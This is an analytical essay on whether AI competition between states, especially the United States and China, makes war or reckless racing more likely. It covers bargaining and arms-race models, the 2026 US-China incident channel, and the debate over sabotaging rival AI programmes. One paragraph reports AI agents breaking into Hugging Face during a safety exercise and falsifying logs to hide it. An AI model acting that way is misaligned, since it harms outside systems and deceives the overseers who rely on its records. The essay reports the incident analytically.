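Those who think dual-use AI is dangerous argue that a government that can't tell why a rival is investing in AI will assume the worst and respond in kind, and the rival will then do the same. Hickey warns that this could lead to escalation neither side intended. Camacho and colleagues find a similar pressure in a model where two countries divide their resources between consumption and arms. When the less advanced country gets better dual-use technology, there is more output to fight over, and both countries arm more. The less advanced country still gains overall, but if it starts far behind and conflict is likely, the more advanced country loses and so has a reason to block the technology, as the United States has tried to do with advanced chips.

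This model supports the claim that dual-use technology encourages arming. It can't show that war becomes more likely, because it fixes the probability of conflict in advance. It also doesn't include either country hiding anything from the other.

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes races for deployable weapons from races for the resources behind them, such as chips, talent and industrial capacity. It concludes from historical cases that races for resources are the most closely associated with paths to war, and argues that AI competition between the United States and China is mainly a race for resources. But countries may fight over resources because they depend on them, which has nothing to do with hidden purposes, so the finding only indirectly supports the idea that ambiguity causes war.

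The dead zone adds another danger because rivals who cannot verify a deal lose one way to ease their competition. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to a race for superhuman AI. Cold War rivals faced the same problem with space technology, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union feared that the American Space Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, and the Reagan administration worried that Soviet docking missions could be cover for attacks on American spacecraft. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

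Yet the superpowers did not go to war over spacecraft. Vaynman and Volpe also put motor vehicles in the dead zone from 1885 onwards, but doubts about a rival's lorry factories are not generally considered a common cause of war. The preventive war model implies that an ambiguous purpose is dangerous only when the technology could change the military balance quickly. Whether AI can do that is disputed.

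### Whether commercial firms give more away

AI companies advertise to win customers, which weapons laboratories don't need to do. In 2025 xAI announced its own Pentagon contract (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, 2025). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed every foreign government that the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Chinese drone companies compete by staging enormous displays, and Ferguson (2026) reports in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that some recent ones coordinated more than 30,000 drones. A foreign army could learn a good deal about Chinese control software from such a display, but not whether the software would work if an enemy jammed its signals.

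Volpe concluded from a study of 3D printing in nuclear programmes that a technology can make motives harder to read and still reveal more about its users. The printers make it easier to produce weapons parts and harder to tell civilian from military aims, but he thinks they could eventually provide more information about what a country is doing.

In the bargaining models, the watching state needs to know its rival's strength but not its motives. Openness about general ability is therefore useful even if the investment's purpose is unclear. This is a good reason to think that commercial investment creates less uncertainty than the same spending in a secret laboratory would.

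Companies are much less open about what happens after an army adopts their models. Hickey notes that developers often test civilian uses in public, while militaries usually test theirs in secret. The Pentagon announced its four AI awards in July 2025, but for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) had to rely on records that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained by suing. The records appeared 14 months after the awards. According to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the records show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A rival can test the public version of an OpenAI model, but that version may refuse requests that the military one accepts.

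The military version of a model may also be trained on combat data that no company owns. Ferguson argues that China's army lacks such data because the country has not fought a war since 1979, and that Ukraine has the best in the world. If he is right, two countries with equally good commercial models could have very different military ones, and testing the commercial models would not reveal the difference.

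## Whether states know their own strength in AI

The arming models assume that a state knows what it has bought. A government can count its missiles and fire a few to see whether they work. When it pays for better AI, it knows what it has spent but may not know how much the AI would help it in a war. If its rival doesn't know either, neither state has private information about the AI's effect.

### Shared ignorance

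Suppose again that two states dispute a prize worth 1 and that war costs each of them 0.1. The watching state can see that its rival has adopted military AI, but neither state knows whether the AI will work in battle. The arming state would win a war with probability 0.6 if the AI works and 0.3 if it doesn't, and both states think the AI has an even chance of working.

Both states therefore agree that the arming state would win a war 45 per cent of the time. War is worth 0.35 to the arming state, and the watching state would give up to 0.55 to avoid it. The watching state offers 0.35, and the arming state accepts.

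Now suppose that the arming state secretly finds out whether its AI works. War is then worth either 0.5 or 0.2 to it. An offer of 0.5 guarantees peace and leaves the watching state with 0.5. An offer of 0.2 leaves the watching state with 0.8 half the time and with a war worth 0.3 the other half, or 0.55 on average. The watching state therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever the AI works.

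| | Neither state knows if the AI works | Only the arming state knows | Both know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.5 or 0.2 |
| Probability of war | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Arming state's average payoff | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Watching state's average payoff | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Two states can thus be very unsure who would win and still settle, as long as they agree on the odds. If the arming state thought its AI had a 90 per cent chance of working and the watching state thought 10 per cent, the arming state would want at least 0.47 and its rival would give up at most 0.43. No deal would satisfy both, even though neither was hiding anything. Fearon's objection to this kind of disagreement is weaker for AI, because there is little evidence and each government sees mainly its own.

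A state that doesn't know how well AI works can still hide that it has invested in it. Suppose that the arming state can secretly buy the AI for 0.1, as in the worked example of secret arming, and that the AI still has an even chance of working. In equilibrium the state buys it 43 per cent of the time, and the chance of war is 29 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the AI were certain to work. An uncertain weapon adds less to a state's strength, so a state buys it only if war is likely enough to repay the cost. The risk of war disappears when the AI's chance of working falls below one third, because secret investment is no longer worth the cost. Shared ignorance therefore makes war less likely mainly where a rival can see the investment, as it can with large data centres.

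### How much governments know about their own AI

The standard measurements of AI ability are failing for the most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and in its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it said its latest figures were not robust. Developers also have private tests, so they probably know more than METR does. But a model that can do long programming tasks may still be of little use to an army, and programming tests cannot show whether it is.

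AI companies are sometimes surprised by their own systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that act on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, that its own agents were probably responsible. The incident is better evidence that OpenAI misjudged what its agents would do than that it misjudged what they could do, but a government planning to use such systems in a war would need to know both.

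Governments know less about the strength of AI models than the companies that build them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could alert each other, each would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A company's knowledge of a model's strength becomes a state's private information only when the company tells the government. Companies that want contracts also have reason to exaggerate, so a government that relies on them may become overconfident, like the arming state that put its AI's chance of working at 90 per cent.

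Combat has shown little about what the strongest AI models add. No two armies that rely on them have fought each other, and where one side has used AI, it is hard to separate its effect from that of drones, satellites and training. Commanders in the 1440s still disagreed about cannon they had already used in sieges. Today's governments seem to know what they have spent on AI and how it scores on tests, but not how much it changes their chance of victory. The arming models therefore describe the decision to invest in AI better than what a government knows afterwards.

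### Races under three kinds of information

Ignorance also affects how carefully states develop a dangerous technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build something like advanced AI or a new biological weapon. Each state has a research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety, because safety work slows it down. State 1 wins the race with probability

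*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

The winner then uses the technology. If its safety is 0.8, the technology works with probability 0.8, and otherwise a disaster hurts both states equally. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing.

The number *m*, called decisiveness, measures how much a small lead improves a state's odds. Suppose two states are equally capable and one gives up 0.1 of safety to go faster. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent if *m* is 2, and to 73 per cent if *m* is 10. Decisiveness is low when researchers don't know which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

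Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their fission results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It then increased spending sharply and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits loosely, since Teller's colleagues had calculated before the test that this was very unlikely.

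In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the extreme case, in which the state with the higher performance always wins. They found that when rivals are hostile enough, a race is more dangerous if each knows the other's capability than if each knows only its own. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.09 means safety of 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance of disaster, while a leader ahead by 0.9 or more takes no risk. Revealing capabilities therefore makes states more careful if they turn out to be far apart and more reckless if they turn out to be close.

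Emery-Xu and colleagues show that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, the two are equally risky at a decisiveness of 6, and openness is safer below that. They also prove that a race in which states don't know their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to think cutting corners will help.

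To simplify the comparison, suppose each state's capability is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a rival's success is worth nothing to the loser. The table gives the chance of disaster in the model under these assumptions.

| What states know | Decisiveness 2 | Decisiveness 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither capability | 0 | 7% |
| Only their own | 4.5% | 21% |
| Both | 3.9% | 32% |

At a decisiveness of 4, two strong states that know only their own strength each think there is a good chance the other is weak, so they choose safety of about 0.95, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. If they learn that they are equally strong, each cuts its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent.

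At a decisiveness of 2, openness helps two weak states. Each would otherwise cut corners for fear of a strong rival, but neither takes any risk once they know they are equal. Knowing about a large gap doesn't help at either level in this example, because a state that gains nothing from its rival's success gambles when it knows it is behind. A large gap therefore reassures states, as Emery-Xu and colleagues expect, only if the loser doesn't mind losing too much.

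The historical cases are mixed evidence for the model. The Soviet Union publicly launched its Sputnik satellite in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons from 1979 and provoked no race. Both cases fit the prediction that rivals close in ability race harder when they know they are close. The third case, the American missile build-up after Soviet boasts, is less relevant because it is mainly about the number of weapons, while the model is about accidents in developing a new one.

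The model also treats capability as given, so it can't show whether secrecy would lead states to invest more, which is the main question in the arming models.

### What a secret test changes

A state can often learn its own strength by testing its AI. In the bargaining example, a state that expects an offer of 0.35 gains by testing in secret. Half the time it learns that war is worth 0.5 to it and refuses the offer, so the test is worth 0.075 to it on average. Like the learning state in Gibilisco and colleagues' model, it will test in secret if testing is cheap enough. The peace that comes from shared ignorance therefore lasts only if tests are expensive, uninformative or easy for the other state to see.

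AI tests are cheap and hard to detect. A nuclear test shakes the ground and a missile launch shows up on radar, but a company can test a model on its own servers without any outsider noticing. Rival states remain equally unsure of their strength in AI because these tests reveal so little about war. This is probably least true of cyberattacks, which a state can rehearse on copies of the software its rival uses. A government might then know precisely how good it is at breaking into networks, but know no more than its rival about what AI adds to a tank division.

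In the bargaining example, publishing the results would remove the risk of war, because the danger arises only when one state alone knows them. In the race, publication can make disaster more likely. At a decisiveness of 4, tests that both states keep secret raise the chance of disaster from 7 to 21 per cent, and publishing the results raises it to 32 per cent. A government therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about war or about a race before it chooses a policy on openness.

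### The US-China dialogue

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks, and that a first session had already taken place.

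InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents count or what each side must disclose. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

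Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue should prevent misunderstanding and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing opposed the restriction. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

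Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi did call for AI to remain under human control. In the bargaining models, a promise that requires no sacrifice and that nobody can check doesn't change a rival's estimate. The two governments may still keep this promise, because neither has an obvious reason to want a machine to start a war.

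The agreement doesn't limit investment or let either side inspect the other, so the arming models predict no change in secret spending. The incident channel could do more, because it addresses what a government's own systems have done by accident. Suppose an AI agent from one country shuts down a hospital in the other, and the victim thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. Guilty and innocent governments would both call it an accident, so that claim alone leaves the estimate at 30 per cent. If the accused government adds evidence that a guilty one could fake only one time in ten, the estimate falls to 4 per cent. But such evidence might reveal what the agent can do, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

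A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a deliberate attacker would lose by sending it. A government can send such a warning only if it quickly finds out what its companies' systems are doing. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

If America and China exchanged methods for testing AI models, better tests would help both governments avoid accidents. But if each kept its results secret, each would learn its own strength without learning the other's. The effect is probably small, since both countries already test their models. Publishing the results as well would reduce the danger of miscalculation in a crisis, but it might speed up the race if the two countries found that they were close. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that America is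 ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, and if the path to the next advance is clear to both, the race model predicts that openness about capabilities would make each side less careful.

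## Attacking or sabotaging a rival's AI programme

A government that fears a rival's future AI may try to stop the rival from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such sabotage already restrains the United States and China. They focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it could endanger every other state by losing control of it, or could keep control and gain weapons that left its rivals at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished rather than accept either outcome. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

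The threats escalate from spying to covert interference with a project, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state cannot protect itself against all of these, because missiles can reach any data centre above ground and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. They would prefer rivals to agree not to attempt such defences, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, make clear in advance how they would escalate, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

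Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats objections to MAIM that he and two colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, first made in 2025. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat of a large attack isn't credible. He also argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that a state that reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack. He thinks the nuclear analogy is backwards, because deterrence held in the Cold War when neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

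AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that each country must be able to observe the other's most advanced work. A country that cannot do so may miss a decisive advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Both errors, missed programmes and false alarms, also appear in the preventive war models.

### A promise nobody can enforce

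In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two causes of war to the AI race and concludes that the commitment problem is the more serious. Algorithms are hard to observe, but a few well-placed spies would give a government a decent idea of its rival's progress. They could not discover whether the rival will keep its promises once it is too strong for anyone to punish. Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence has a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such a decisive advantage. If that country could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave others alone, its rivals would much prefer this to war. He therefore looks for ways to make promises binding, such as much better lie detection, or an AI that would refuse to help its own country subjugate others. Rivals would still have to check that the AI's owner could not retrain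 it.

Two of Delaney's readers disputed the size of the danger. One put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, mainly because it is hard to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The other expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product whose military uses would grow slowly, as those of computers did.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon too argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Destroying all of the rival's weapons at once would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The rival could also add decoys, hide its weapons better or find other ways to deliver them, mostly without advanced AI of its own. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's,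 but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, promises matter less, because a state with superintelligence would still have to fear retaliation.

Debs and Monteiro's two-period model suggests a different reply, because in it a state's inability to promise restraint leads to war only if its investment may go unnoticed. That inability gives a rival reason to attack the programme, but the state would not start it if the rival were sure to see it. Delaney's ranking of the two causes, lack of commitment and poor information, is most defensible for a programme that pays for itself commercially before anyone can attack, because the threat of attack may not deter such a programme even when it is visible.

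### What the preventive war model needs to know

MAIM is a claim that the threat of attack deters. In the two-period model, the threat deters only if the arming state would probably be caught. The detection probability must be at least 1 − *K*/*G*, where *G* is again the discounted gain in power and *K* is the cost of investing.

The illustrative gain of 0.27 came from a capability that raised the arming state's value for war from 0.3 to 0.6 for one period. If the gain is permanent, the condition that Debs and Monteiro derive for a rivalry without a fixed end is stricter, because the state pays for the investment once and benefits in every later period. The table gives the detection probability required when both states value the next period at 0.9 times the present one.

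| Cost of investing | Gain lasts one period | Gain is permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.981 |
| 0.01 | 0.963 | 0.996 |

When a technology is cheap and decisive, keeping the peace requires almost certain detection. Suppose the watching state detects 19 programmes out of 20 before they are ready. If a programme costs 0.05 and the gain lasts one period, there is peace. If it costs 0.01 instead, the arming state invests 98 per cent of the time and the chance of war is 95 per cent. Real governments wouldn't be so sensitive to a small change in cost, but lower costs still make war more likely, which is bad for MAIM if a state can get ahead in AI cheaply.

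**Size of the power shift.** Suppose AI with a decisive advantage would make the arming state certain to win a war, raising its value for war from 0.3 to 0.9, a discounted gain of 0.54. If superintelligence has a one in two chance of bringing such an advantage and otherwise changes nothing, the average gain is 0.27, more than the 0.2 that a war wastes. If the chance is one in ten, the average gain is 0.054, and the watching state would rather tolerate the programme than fight. The disagreement between Delaney and his reader is enough to decide whether an attack makes sense. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination as the first of the four claims the proposal rests on.

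Nobody has measured this term, and leaders will act on what they believe about it. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about advanced AI might increase the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking the risk. Only the average matters in the model, but in practice a government that expects to learn more soon has a good reason to wait.

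Analysts know roughly what a large data centre costs to build. The model, however, uses the cost after commercial income, which may be close to zero, and the cost of secret algorithms, which few outsiders know. But a strike on a data centre would also destroy property that earns money. If being caught meant a further loss of 0.1 for the arming state, the necessary detection probability would fall from 0.815 to 0.59 for a programme costing 0.05, and from 0.963 to 0.70 for one costing 0.01. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could also threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would have the same effect.

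The losses from open war between nuclear powers could exceed anything AI is likely to bring. Suppose a missile strike on data centres carried a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear war that did damage worth ten times the disputed prize. This would add the full value of the prize (1) to the average waste, nearly twice the 0.54 at stake in the decisive case. The calculation changes only if a government thinks its survival is at risk, because it may then see no limit to what it could lose by waiting. The nuclear weapons that AI might one day neutralise will also still work when a government must decide whether to attack.

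Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. A possible reason, based on the model, is that a state that already has the technology may expect a war to do it less damage, and it has a monopoly to lose.

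In the rivalry without a fixed end, the longer a strike delays the rival, the smaller the threat that justifies it. With the same numbers, if the rival can start again in the next period, war is worth fighting only to prevent a permanent rise of at least 22 percentage points in the rival's chance of victory. That threshold falls to 12 points if the strike stops the rival for one further period, and to 5 points if it stops the rival for five further periods.

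How far an attack would set back an AI programme is a guess. Bombs destroy chips, but researchers remember their methods and can keep copies of their models elsewhere. The central estimate from December 2025 is that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given model sixfold each year. At that rate, a country that lost five-sixths of its computing power could train the same model a year later on what remained. The delay would still matter, because its rival would have advanced in the meantime.

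The probability of detection is close to one for the largest data centres but much lower for a new algorithm, an unreleased model or a decision to put commercial AI to military use. A rival deciding whether to attack needs to know about the last three, so it may see almost all of the spending and still fall short of the threshold.

| Term | What outsiders know about it for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Power shift | a guess; the two estimates of the chance of a decisive advantage are under 10 and over 50 per cent |
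| Cost of investing | construction costs fairly well; the cost after sales, and the cost of secret methods, poorly |
| Cost of a strike | very high for open war between nuclear powers; a guess for sabotage |
| Length of the setback | a guess |
| Detection | close to 1 for large sites; low, and unmeasured, for methods and purpose |

### Progress without a clear line

In the model, the new capability arrives all at once. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. He also expects many of its advantages to take years to reach factories and armies. He adds that Chinese experts, according to most reports, also see the competition as gradual.

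It is hard to justify a war over one small step by a rival. If the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 comes in six steps of 0.05, the watching state loses 0.045 from each step and 0.27 from all six. It would lose 0.2 from a war, so no single step is worth one. If it had to decide at the first step, it should attack only if it was at least 69 per cent sure that the other five would follow. If it can decide later, it has even more reason to wait, and at each later step the remaining loss is smaller. Gradual progress therefore makes preventive war less likely, but it also weakens MAIM, because a rival can always take one more step without provoking an attack.

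Governments could try to draw a red line themselves. Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a precise red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it, and that leaders dislike committing themselves to retaliate. Brundage proposes that states agree on safety and security standards for AI, check compliance through audits, and respond to violations with measures ranging from trade restrictions to, in extreme cases, military threats by a coalition. It is much easier to see that a state has refused an audit than that its AI has crossed a threshold of ability. But the states that the standards were meant to restrain would have to agree to them.

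Hendrycks and colleagues reject the view that AI progress will be gradual. They fear that once AI can do AI research without people, even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year. A state watching for the next small advance might then miss several large ones. Nobody has yet seen research speed up like this, so the case for an early attack depends on a forecast.

Slow progress may also be dangerous. Kreps argues that the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from a long period before human-level AI arrives when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, since competitors in a hurry neglect safety. Kreps's argument fits the preventive war model better, because each extra period of doubt gives states another chance to attack on suspicion. It would be stronger if anyone could ensure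 that a faster race was also more open, but so far companies under competitive pressure have published less.

### Sabotage short of war

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state watching its rival can only attack or hold back. Against an AI programme, it also has less drastic options. These make war less likely, but they can also make its threat too weak to deter the rival.

In the two-period example, suppose that the watching state can sabotage a programme, which lowers its own payoff by 0.02, including the risk of retaliation. Sabotage works half the time and does the arming state no other harm. If the watching state detects a programme, it gets 1.06 by doing nothing, 1.13 by going to war and 1.175 by sabotage, so it chooses sabotage. The arming state still has an even chance of gaining 0.27, or 0.135 on average, and investing takes 0.05, so it invests even if its rival can see everything.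 If war were the only possible response, a visible programme would be too dangerous to start.

This happens whenever sabotage works between a third and about 81 per cent of the time. Below that range the watching state prefers war, and above it sabotage alone can deter a visible programme. Schram found the same pattern with air strikes, where a state better at limited force became less likely to carry out its threat to invade.

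When detection is also imperfect, the probability of detection multiplied by the success rate of sabotage must exceed the threshold. For a programme costing 0.01, both would have to be about 98 per cent. Repeated attempts help, since three independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would stop 88 per cent of programmes. But the victim will probably improve its defences after the first attempt.

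The table compares war with two kinds of sabotage when the watching state detects half of all programmes and investing costs 0.05.

| | War is the only response | Sabotage works 50% of the time | Sabotage works 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arming state invests | 85% | 100% | 15% |
| Watching state attacks or sabotages | 79% | 100% | 83% |
| Share of these actions against a state without a programme | 12% | 0 | 83% |
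| Arming state gets the new capability | 16% | 50% | 3% |

If one act of sabotage in twenty led to war, the chance of war in the last two columns would be 4 or 5 per cent, against 79 per cent in the first. This is the best argument for sabotage. But the watching state loses so little by effective sabotage that a suspicion of 8 per cent is enough to justify it, compared with 74 per cent for war. Most sabotage therefore hits states that have done nothing, and in practice it would hit companies running commercial services. Inspections would help, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, if the two sides could agree on them.

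The main precedent cited for sabotaging a rival's AI programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. It supports the claim that a state can covertly sabotage a well-guarded programme. It is weaker evidence for deterrence, because Iran went on enriching uranium, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. Data centres have also become military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though it did so during a war that had already begun and not to stop an AI programme.

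Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training are hard to predict, which would help hide some kinds of interference. A state that mistakes sabotage for an error by its own engineers learns nothing about its rival's willingness to act. A state may also blame its rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate for an attack that never happened. Mueller points out that retaliation is a poor deterrent against a saboteur who expects to stay hidden. However, attacks that are easy to hide may also do less damage.

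A state that is behind may not want to sabotage the leader. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. Sabotaging the research would destroy what China hoped to take. This strategy makes sense only if China expects to catch up before the United States can use its lead.

Several critics would rather protect AI programmes from sabotage than threaten to sabotage a rival's. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse, hide and defend its own while keeping up in research. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want, whoever leads the race, a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

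Such defences would have to be very good to remove the temptation to attack. In the example, if war is too damaging to consider, the watching state will sabotage a programme it has detected if the chance of success is at least about 7 per cent. Mueller argues more generally that even a tiny chance of success may be reason enough to attack when an attack costs almost nothing. If the defences did work, rivals would lose their means of stopping a dangerous project, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable. Their preference is reasonable if superintelligence would be decisive or uncontrollable and rivals could recognise it in time. If its effects are gradual, as Mazarr expects, resilience is the safer policy.
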